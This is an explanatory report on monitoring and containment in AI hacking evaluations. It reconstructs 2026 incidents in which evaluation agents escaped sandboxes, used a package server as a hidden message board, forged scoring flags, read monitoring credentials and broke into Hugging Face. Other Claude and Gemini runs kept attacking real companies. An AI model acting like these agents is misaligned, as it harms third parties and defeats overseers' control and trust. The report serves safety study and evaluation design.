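# Live monitoring of AI models during evaluations: what it should detect and how it differs from containment

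## What containment and monitoring each do in an evaluation

AI developers, government institutes and specialist companies test new AI models for dangerous abilities, usually before public release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers typically give a model questions or scenarios and analyse how it responds. Some of these tests, or evaluations, measure what the model can do in areas such as hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour such as lying, or check a company's safety procedures. A developer that finds a strong hacking ability may make the model refuse hacking requests from the general public. One that finds bad behaviour may disclose it or postpone the release.

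Testing a model's ability to hack requires letting it hack something. Testers therefore use containment, which means building barriers that keep the activity inside a closed environment, and live monitoring, which means collecting and judging evidence of the activity while they can still stop it. Several incidents in 2026 made live monitoring a higher priority, especially one in July in which OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring and tighter control of internet access as two of the three changes AISI had to complete before resuming its riskiest tests.

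### Runs, agents and sandboxes

An evaluation run is one attempt by a model at a test task, from launch to final score. A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when testers connect it to tools, such as a command line or a browser, and let it take many steps towards a goal. The model writes a command, the surrounding software executes it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes another command. This repeats until the task ends or the run hits a limit. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before acting or answering. The software records the messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs in a transcript.

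This loop lets an agent redesign its strategy partway through a test to get a better score. Ordinary software does not do this, as Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation*. If one approach fails, the agent can plan again, try another tool, or write new code. Testers often specify the outcome but not the method, so any service within reach may be useful to the agent, including one the tester never considered part of the test.

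The run takes place in a sandbox, a closed computer environment. The sandbox is seldom completely sealed, because agents need software to work with. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI describes sandboxes that gave each agent a usable computer, with internal servers supplying copies of public software packages so that the agent did not have to contact the internet for them.

Scope is the set of systems, data and methods that the agent may use for a task. It often differs from what the sandbox allows the agent to reach.

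In a hypothetical evaluation, a tester gives an agent a small program with a known flaw and asks it to exploit the flaw by making the program do something its author never intended. The agent succeeds if it reads a secret string that only a working exploit can reveal. The sandbox has no internet connection, and the only other machine the agent can reach is an internal package server. The agent may install software from this server but may not attack it.

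### Why testers switch safeguards off

A company that sells access to a model normally uses production classifiers, automatic filters that detect and block high-risk activity. OpenAI runs its cyber tests without them to estimate the most a model can do. If the filter stayed on in the example and the agent failed, the tester could not tell whether the model was unable to write the exploit or the filter had blocked it. A developer needs to know what the model can do without the filter to decide how strong its safeguards must be.

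Testers reduce or disable models' safeguards often enough that the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), singles out the practice among the higher-risk tests it covers. Some testers loosen the sandbox too. AISI gave its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Irregular, which runs such tests for AI developers, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that controlled access is sometimes critical to a realistic evaluation, but acknowledges that it may let models exceed the containment boundary.

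The agents in OpenAI's July tests also ran without the standing instructions that tell its coding product to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could cut the tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems to less than one per cent of the baseline. This is a company's early figure about its own product, but a reduction is believable. The set-up that most clearly shows a model's ability lacks much of what normally restrains the model. For this reason, Lu recommends nesting, in which evaluators relax selected safeguards inside the sandbox but keep an outer boundary at full strength.

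### Limiting, knowing and acting

Containment uses barriers to restrict what an agent can reach or change, whether or not anyone is watching. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists sandboxes that restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and network perimeters that cut a whole cluster of machines off from the internet. Lu observes that blocking the public internet with a network rule doesn't require understanding how the agent plans to solve its task, so fairly simple controls can help constrain a very capable agent. But a barrier enforces only the rules people wrote for the routes they considered.

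Containment fails when the agent reaches or changes something outside the boundary, and the cause can be mundane. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a test with Irregular in which the model's instructions ruled out internet access but the environment provided it.

Live monitoring shows operators what is happening during an evaluation but does not stop anything by itself. The monitor may be a person, a program with fixed rules or a second AI model, and it may use the transcript, network records or both. It fails if it misses an out-of-scope action, if a correct alert arrives too late, or if so many alerts are wrong that people stop reading them. When there are no alerts, operators may also be unable to tell whether nothing is wrong or the monitor has broken down. Three US agencies addressed this problem in ten voluntary practices published in October 2026.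 According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, under these practices operators should have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering as well as for unintended activity.

Response means acting on what monitoring detects. Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November 2026, separates the decision to stop a job from the stop itself. A monitoring system decides that a job should stop and sends a request, and Control Room then cuts the job off from further model output within 35 seconds at most (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). Response fails when an alert reaches people who leave the run going, as happened at OpenAI in the weeks before the July incident. It also fails if something the agent set up outlasts the stop, such as a program that keeps running without it, a task scheduled for later, or work handed to another agent. Lu wants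 a separate check for these after every shutdown.

Official documents classify containment and monitoring differently. The Australian guidance groups the tools that constrain, observe and evaluate an agent under one name, the "AI testing harness". OpenAI, in a statement on tests by outside parties, lists isolation, monitoring and stop conditions as separate matters to settle. Classifying by function is safer than classifying by equipment, because one device can do two jobs. For example, the US practices recommend a strict list of permitted network destinations, with the permitted traffic passing through a monitored gateway. The list provides containment, and the gateway's log provides data for monitoring. If no person or program examines the log during the run, the test has containment but no live monitoring.

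### Scoring, later review and production safeguards

Every evaluation includes scoring, but a scorer checks only the result, not how the agent got it, so scoring is not a form of monitoring. In the example, the scorer checks whether the agent submitted the right secret string. An agent that found the string on the package server would get full marks without showing the ability the test was supposed to measure.

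Post-run review examines the records of a run after it has ended. It can be very thorough because reviewers have time, full records and hindsight. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a workflow in which AI reviewers read transcripts and people check what they flag. NIST found it useful to start with "overzealous" reviewers, which might flag every internet search, because staff could discard false alarms later but could not recover behaviour the reviewers had missed. AISI publishes tools for similar work, including Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's steps and choose what to investigate. But post-run review cannot prevent anything in the run it examines. When Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs in the summer of 2026, it found three cases in which models had reached real systems. SC Media notes that two of the affected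 organisations had not detected the activity before Anthropic told them.

The same software can monitor a run live or review its records afterwards, and the two uses differ only in timing. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a case of each. The live case was in September 2026, when a monitor flagged a model that had reached the live internet during training, and a person was reviewing the alert while the run was still under way. OpenAI also replayed the stored records of the July incident through its new monitors, which produced an early alert. The replay is evidence about how the monitors might have performed during the incident, but it came too late to stop the run.

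Production safeguards are closer to live evaluation monitoring, since they watch and intervene in real time. But a production cyber classifier detects dangerous hacking, which is the assigned task in a hacking test. OpenAI argues that its production classifiers would have flagged the July test runs as unsafe. That is probably true but offers limited reassurance, because a classifier that flags the task itself would presumably flag a well-behaved run too. A live monitor for evaluations has to distinguish attacks the tester requested from those nobody requested, and it can do so only if it has a statement of the task's scope. The US agencies' definition of an incident relies on the same distinction. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it covers significant uninstructed actions that compromise the controls by which an operator defines the intended task scope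 or ensures human oversight.

### Blocking review

Blocking review is hard to classify as containment or monitoring because it does both, observing a proposed action and preventing it unless it is approved. In Lu's version, several supervisors (AI systems, people or a mixture) receive each proposed tool call together with the assigned task, the agent's permissions and the history of the run. The controls then allow the action, block it, or pause it until a person has reviewed it. OpenAI's coding product uses a narrower form, in which a second model reviews only tool calls that need elevated permissions. Anthropic built a blocking review for its test environments. According to a company statement carried by WDEZ, a classifier looks for attempts to probe or escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the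 task and raises an alert.

Anthropic's classifier does all three jobs within moments. Recognising an escape attempt is monitoring, holding back the tool call is containment, and ending the task is response. But if the classifier misjudges an escape attempt as harmless, it neither blocks the attempt nor raises an alarm. An ordinary network barrier with an independent monitor behind it does not have that weakness, because a mistake in one does not disable the other.

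Unlike monitoring alone, blocking review can stop an action before it begins. However, each review takes time and computing power, and refusals can teach the agent which actions the reviewer rejects. If the agent then changes its approach, the tester is measuring how it behaves under supervision. Ending the task, as Anthropic does, avoids this problem but loses the rest of the run. Lu also describes a silent monitor, which collects records through a one-way channel and never passes its findings back to the agent. Blocking review can also leave a gap in coverage, because a reviewer that approves the launch of a program may not get another chance to judge what the program does later.

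### Four actions in the sandbox

The agent in the invented example might do any of the following in the course of one run.

| Action | Containment | What a monitor can pick up | What a responder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking the test program | Allows it and keeps the effects in the sandbox | Exploit attempts, all within scope | Leave the run alone |
| Installing a package | Allows it, from the package server only | A request for a named package, perhaps with a reason in the chain of thought | Usually nothing; query a package that the task has no use for |
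| Scanning the package server for weaknesses | Allows the connection, because installation needs the same route | Many requests that no installation calls for | Pause or end the run; check other runs that use the server |
| Contacting an outside site | Refuses the connection, if the barrier works | A refused attempt, or a live connection if the barrier has failed | Investigate a refused attempt; stop the run at once if the connection is live |

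The attack on the test program is the only item in the table that the tester explicitly requested, but out of context it looks like the worst one. A monitor without the task description would raise an alarm in every run.

Installing a package and scanning the package server use the same network route. A rule that lets the agent reach the server allows both, unless someone narrows it to the exact requests an installation needs. During a scan, the agent is already out of scope, looking for a weakness in the one machine that might give it access to other systems, but the boundary is still intact, so containment gives the tester no sign of the scan. Use of the server that looks routine can also be a problem, as in Lu's example of an agent that uploads a message to a shared package service and so opens a channel to other agents that are supposed to be working separately.

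The responder has to judge whether to end the run after a scan. Lu would sometimes let a run continue after a failure that the evaluators had anticipated, since they may learn something from the agent's next move. They would have to stop it once real systems or people could be affected, the run exceeded agreed limits, or they could no longer monitor it properly. The run could therefore continue if the package server was built only for this test and will be thrown away afterwards. If other teams depend on the server, it is already a real system, and there is a strong case for stopping.

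Containment works when the barrier blocks the agent's attempt to contact an outside site. The attempt still deserves attention, because the agent can plan again and may next try a route that nobody has closed. If the connection goes through, the faulty barrier gives no warning, and the tester depends on a monitor to find out in time. The responder can then end the run, cut the network and warn the site's owner. These steps may not undo a change the agent has already made to the site or recover data already sent there.

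## The Hugging Face incident and the warnings that were missed

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. A week after the break-in ended, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible, although its staff had seen warning signs since May. The fullest public record of these missed warnings is OpenAI's own technical report, so OpenAI chose which ones to describe.

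### The evaluation and its isolation

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. An agent proves it has succeeded by submitting a "flag", a secret string like the one in the earlier sandbox example.

OpenAI gave each run its own container, an isolated environment, and controlled network access separately, so an agent that took over its container should still have had no way out. Agents installed software from an internal package server, JFrog's Artifactory. Some workloads could also read web pages through a central cache. OpenAI intended these controls to keep agents from reaching forbidden destinations and to let staff trace network activity to the model responsible.

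The package server, Artifactory, undermined both aims. OpenAI had given many workloads the same login, which must have made it harder to tell one agent's activity from another's. The server also did not keep its users apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents in supposedly separate sandboxes could notice one another from the packages the server had fetched. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gave them access to its records after the incident.

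### Notes on the package server in May

Agents first wrote a file to the server on 20 April, as far as OpenAI can tell. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) describes an earlier conference talk in which OpenAI staff dated the start of the incident to 7 May. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online documents it couldn't open. It tried to use Artifactory to reach the internet, failed, and left a stray file behind. On 12 May, another agent was missing a file and left a note on the server asking any agent that had it to upload it. The next day, agents began finding such notes and adding their own, using the server as a message board.

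OpenAI doesn't mention anyone noticing this as it began. The agents posted their notes using the login OpenAI had given them and exploited no flaw, so a tool that looked only for break-ins would have found nothing wrong. To catch the notes, a person or program would have had to check why agents were writing messages on a server meant for downloading software.

On 26 May, at 18:24 UTC, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet, relying partly on information from the message board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and instances of forbidden internet access, which is the first signal OpenAI is known to have received. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company knew of the internet access from late May.

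OpenAI does not say which team this was, how it interpreted what it saw, whom it told, or whether anyone considered stopping the runs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that OpenAI saw models escaping and let the evaluation run. That goes slightly beyond the evidence for May, since OpenAI reports the observation but no decision. Either way, the agents kept using the server, and by late June they were explicitly sharing techniques for getting past its restrictions.

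Other agents reached the internet the same evening through the web cache. Using Hugging Face login tokens that their owners had accidentally made public, they created a repository on the site and set up a relay there for further internet traffic. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July attack, which began more than six weeks later. But OpenAI's agents were already using other people's Hugging Face accounts without permission in May, and apparently no one at the company noticed.

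Missing the signals in May had consequences beyond the runs themselves, because much of the activity happened during training, when a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced improvised communication between agents in this way, and that the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply over one training run. That run contributed to the research model that later led the attack.

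### The alert of 27 June

At 20:15 UTC on 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, which is a search across a network for services that respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

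Detection worked. The alert was correct and arrived while the run was still under way, and the people who received it found the cause. The failure was the later decision to let the run continue.

OpenAI gives no reason for the decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning, and that omission matters most here. The staff may have thought that scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, or that the sandbox would confine whatever the agents did. Either belief would explain ignoring the port sweep, but not the rest of what the responders had found. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, and no ExploitGym task called for a message board between them. They were also supposed to use the package server only to install software. Those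 two findings were good grounds for at least pausing the run.

It is also unclear how much the responders knew. OpenAI describes evidence of administrator control only in its account of a later investigation, on 5 July. If the responders had not found that evidence by 27 June, they were deciding how to respond to what they believed was an agent that had only gone out of scope, when agents had already taken over the server. The agents kept that control for more than a week, and from 29 June they ran their own code on the server.

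### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July the agents sent Artifactory so much traffic that it stopped working. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the outage prompted the investigation. By then the agents had controlled the server for almost nine days without OpenAI's knowledge.

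This time the responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories and added code that could run commands on the server. They correctly concluded that agents had compromised the server at administrator level. They quickly took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, limited the requests agents could make, and reported the flaw to JFrog.

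These were sensible repairs to a compromised server, but they did much less about the agents that caused the compromise. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the message board or its significance at this point, but its own responders had identified the board eight days earlier. Rebuilding the server erased the old messages, but the research model had trained during the weeks when agents had a message board and internet access. Its agents soon found a new way to leave notes.

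Another warning sign appeared before testing resumed. OpenAI's table of events lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server at 12:56 on 6 July, less than twelve hours after it came online. The new restrictions had worked, but something inside the research network was still trying to get out by the same route. OpenAI mentions no alert or inquiry at the time.

Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers then launched several large ExploitGym experiments with at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days.

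### Internet access and the breach

At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached a public web page for reporting software bugs. The earliest post-restart run that Wijk and colleagues examined had begun only about three hours before. OpenAI describes no alert about this, or about anything else until 19 July.

Monitoring could have picked up a great deal in the meantime. Agents had a new message board by the afternoon of 8 July, and late that evening one of them started a second, which became the main one. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. On 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way around them. The blocked attempt could have given staff an early reason to look at the run, but nobody appears to have received it as a warning. OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding rather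 than research runs.

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that someone had left in a public dataset, and shared them on the board. The breach itself began at 04:38 on 11 July, when a Hugging Face production server first returned internal configuration data to an agent. By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 production workers (the machines that process datasets), gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to a single worker to administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

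The attack had already slowed when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents had stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' AI analysis identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but could not find out which one. Neither they nor OpenAI suggest that anyone did this because of the attack.

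Hugging Face later published its own reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 attacker actions (quoted in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The company grouped these into about 6,280 clusters, the last of which ended at 14:14 on 13 July, according to a longer extract posted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The action count includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover. Its first announcement had mentioned tens of thousands of automated actions, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

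Hugging Face detected the attack and ended it almost six days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Hugging Face could treat any intruder in its production systems as hostile, whereas OpenAI had asked its agents to hack and needed to notice that they were attacking the wrong target. But an agent with no authorised route to the internet was connecting to outside services for days, and recognising that as a problem doesn't require a subtle judgement about scope.

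### The alert of 19 July

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI says it contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Reuters reported, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI’s loss of control*, that the two companies did not communicate until around 20 July. Both accounts could be true if the first contact was a routine customer enquiry. In either case, OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its own tests.

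At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged unusual requests about identities and permissions, linked to Artifactory. By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this activity was separate from the events leading to Hugging Face. Responders connected the alert to ExploitGym but at first saw no link to the breach in the news.

They began stopping the runs at 17:37. The agents had kept going during the investigation. At 14:43 agents were reading stored secrets in OpenAI's cloud systems. They read 956 in all, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. At 15:59 agents took control of the host machine of one of the Artifactory containers, and at 16:48 one of them created an administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later. In a separate run on the same day, another unreleased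 model found key material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents would not have removed that material.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced after the attack, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

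### How long detection took

OpenAI's table of events gives exact times, from which the main intervals follow by subtraction.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain administrator control of Artifactory (26 June, 20:15) | Responders open a security incident (5 July, 19:50) | 8 days 23 hours 35 minutes |
| First internet access after the rebuild (8 July, 00:06) | First data taken from a Hugging Face production server (11 July, 04:38) | 3 days 4 hours 32 minutes |
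| First internet access after the rebuild (8 July, 00:06) | Monitoring alert (19 July, 12:03) | 11 days 11 hours 57 minutes |
| Monitoring alert (19 July, 12:03) | First steps to stop the runs (19 July, 17:37) | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The interval of about eleven and a half days, if anything, makes OpenAI's monitoring look better than it was, because the alert that ended it concerned different activity, on OpenAI's own systems. No monitor at OpenAI is known to have detected the internet access or the attack on Hugging Face while either was happening. If the agents had left OpenAI's infrastructure alone, the interval could have been longer, although Hugging Face had found OpenAI's server name in its own investigation and would presumably have contacted OpenAI.

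The second interval, a little over three days, is more useful for designing a monitor because it is how long OpenAI had to prevent the breach after the agents first got out. Staff could have missed the first connection, spent a day mistaking the activity for a network fault, and still have stopped the runs before the agents took anything from Hugging Face.

The last interval, five and a half hours, is a minimum for the time from alert to control, because it ends when responders *began* to stop the runs. OpenAI had completely blocked new ExploitGym launches by 20 July. On 23 July it reported that all workloads using the research model's family had been shut down, but it had overlooked one version, which it found and shut down on 29 July.

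### The independent investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' original reasoning intact, and a copy of the main message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the research model themselves or search OpenAI's systems directly.

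About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The transcripts also changed the accepted explanation of the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended, and within hours of starting the board they had worked out how to produce a valid flag without doing the task. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their flags look honestly earned. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. That explanation deserves less weight because Hugging Face could see only what the agents did to its systems, while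 Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning.

The part of the package server that held the message board contained about 20 million entries, of which some 1.2 million were part of messages or files. On a first inspection, fewer than 5 per cent of the others looked like ordinary use, and most seemed to come from agents trying to cheat. Unlike OpenAI's staff, the investigators knew where to look, but with misuse this common, even a small random sample of entries would have revealed it.

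The investigation has substantial limits. OpenAI set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the team read dates from 7 July or later. The team saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt. Its remit excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's earlier history of improvised message boards. No outsider has therefore published an examination of the 27 June decision, even though it falls within the period.

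OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. It limited quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and withheld some figures. The team state that, apart from redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that this influenced some of their drafting choices.

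The team traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them and estimated that its data covered just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Around 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified, all of them small tests as far as the team could tell.

People could not read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), so the team delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One of these analysis agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's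 code under a harmless description, the analysis failed to make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the analysis agents had lied deliberately but are not confident that they would have caught it. The broad counts are probably about right, because the team could check them against the records, but the individual accounts of what agents intended are less reliable.

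### Signals nobody received and signals people misjudged

At the time, nobody seems to have noticed the early notes on the server, the failed connection attempts of 6 July, the internet access of 8 July or the breach itself. Better data collection, or a monitor that examined these runs, might have exposed them. But people did have the evidence from the observation in late May and the alert of 27 June, so better detection would not have helped in those cases. OpenAI lacked a rule to stop a run when agents communicated across sandboxes or reached the internet without permission.

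The response to the July outage falls somewhere between the two. The responders understood and repaired the security breach, but the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board, which an internal team had seen in May and on-call staff had traced in June. If either observation had reached them, they would have had reason to ask why the agents were cooperating before they restarted tens of thousands of them.

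OpenAI partly concedes this, saying that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but it does not say which ones. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* more bluntly describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, blames inadequate monitoring systems that did not alert the researchers running the evaluation. That criticism is fair for 8 to 19 July, but the monitoring did raise an alert on 27 June.

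Stopping the run on 27 June would not by itself have prevented the breach. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to runs launched from 7 July onwards, and they escaped through a flaw that the July repairs had not addressed. A stop would have helped only if it had led OpenAI to investigate the agents' behaviour and hold off similar tests until it understood the cause. The outage did halt the tests, but OpenAI restarted them within about two days.

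Pressure to keep testing may have played a part. On 29 September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that two employees had emailed senior executives months before the incident, warning that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Marcus (2026) reproduces the key passage in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The newspaper saw the messages, but the claim that no new security measures followed rests on the unnamed employees' account. Nothing published so far connects this exchange with the on-call staff's advice on 27 June.

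## Why containment alone is not enough

The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out by exploiting flaws in the software meant to hold them. In other tests in 2026, agents from four developers reached real organisations through an internet connection that should have been closed. Both kinds of failure support an argument for monitoring dangerous tests even when the sandbox looks sound. The argument has five premises:

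1. Useful tests of dangerous abilities need capable agents with working tools.
2. Working tools need connections to other systems.
3. Testers will misconfigure some of those connections, and others will contain flaws that nobody knows about.
4. A barrier can fail without anyone noticing.
5. Harm can grow until someone does notice.

If all five hold, testers need a way of detecting an escape that still works after the barrier has failed.

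### Tools and connections

The argument applies only to tests of what a model can carry out. A tester can ask a model questions about biology without giving it tools or a network. In one scenario, though, Irregular tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database. The model had to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Without tools, it could only have described those steps.

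Giving an agent tools doesn't always require a connection. Testers can install software before a run begins, and most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations have no internet connection. But testers can't always predict what an agent will need, so many provide something like OpenAI's package server. Even a sandbox with no internet access usually has one link to the outside, because the model runs on other machines and its commands have to reach the sandbox. When an outside firm tests a developer's unreleased model, that link presumably runs between the two companies.

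OpenAI concluded after July that denying agents direct internet access had not been enough, because the agents could reach shared services that were connected to the internet. So most tests of agents involve some connection, though often not to the internet.

### The open connection at Irregular

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched its own records for anything similar to the Hugging Face attack. It began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in that attack, and reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. On the first day, it found transcripts that suggested internet access and stopped all cyber evaluations. By 24 July it had identified six runs in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

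All six runs used test environments from Irregular. Claude's task was to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden flag. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection until the July review.

Four of the runs, all with Claude Opus 4.7, affected the same company, whose web domain happened to match the name of the fictional target. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real company, took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In each run it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

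In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials taken from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be unacceptable, but it then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.

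In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the company was real.

Anthropic tried to notify all three organisations on 27 July. It reached two, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Three days later it was still trying to reach the third.

Other developers had used Irregular's environments too. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. OpenAI's models had also been told there was no internet access. OpenAI does not say whether the site's owner had noticed.

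Meta's case became public in early August. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites an unnamed source who said Muse Spark 1.1 had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident to Osmonbekov (2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*) and promised a full account once it had the facts. Its short statement didn't address what the victim knew. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned both Meta's containment and its ability to detect anomalies in real time.

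Google's case took the longest to become public. According to Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026), Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, one by guessing passwords and two by using credentials it had found in a public repository. Irregular notified the affected developers in late July, and Google confirmed the case in September after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. Google says it made sure that the three companies knew, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that at least one had not found out on its own.

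Google decided that it did not need to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked as intended, with Gemini stopping itself each time, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). This reasoning is too generous, since Gemini stopped only after it had got in, and Google learned of the incident about two months later. Testers also can't count on a model to stop itself, given that Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and kept attacking it.

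### One mistake or several?

Irregular says that the public disclosures all refer to the same underlying issue, which began with a single scenario, the malicious-employee test. The matching company name appears in the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google cases. But Anthropic describes three different fictional scenarios, and a name clash does not explain the package on PyPI or the scan of 9,000 targets. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. Most likely, all the cases involved an open connection and only some involved the matching name.

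The disclosures from four developers may all come from one misconfiguration at one supplier, so they may not be four independent confirmations that barriers fail. They are better evidence of how far a single mistake can spread when competing developers use the same tester. Separate evidence for unknown flaws comes from OpenAI's package server, where agents found several.

A test can also become unsafe even if the tester changes nothing. Irregular normally checks that a fictional company name doesn't belong to a real company, but somebody may register the name later. Irregular now recommends repeating the check before each run. Woodward points out that Irregular has not said whether the name was registered later in this case or its staff missed that it was already taken.

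### How the failures went unnoticed

An open connection doesn't make a test crash. The agent still works, and the scorer returns a result that looks like any other. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It has not published the number of incidents, so outsiders can't check this rate, but Anthropic's figures also suggest that incidents are rare, with six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six.

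But the failures left some evidence, because all three Claude models considered in their written reasoning whether they had reached real systems. For the earliest incidents, that evidence was stored for at least twelve weeks before anyone at Anthropic looked for it. The open connection was presumably also there in every run with the affected set-up, whether or not the agent used it. A routine test that tried to contact an outside address from inside the sandbox could have exposed the fault before any agent found it.

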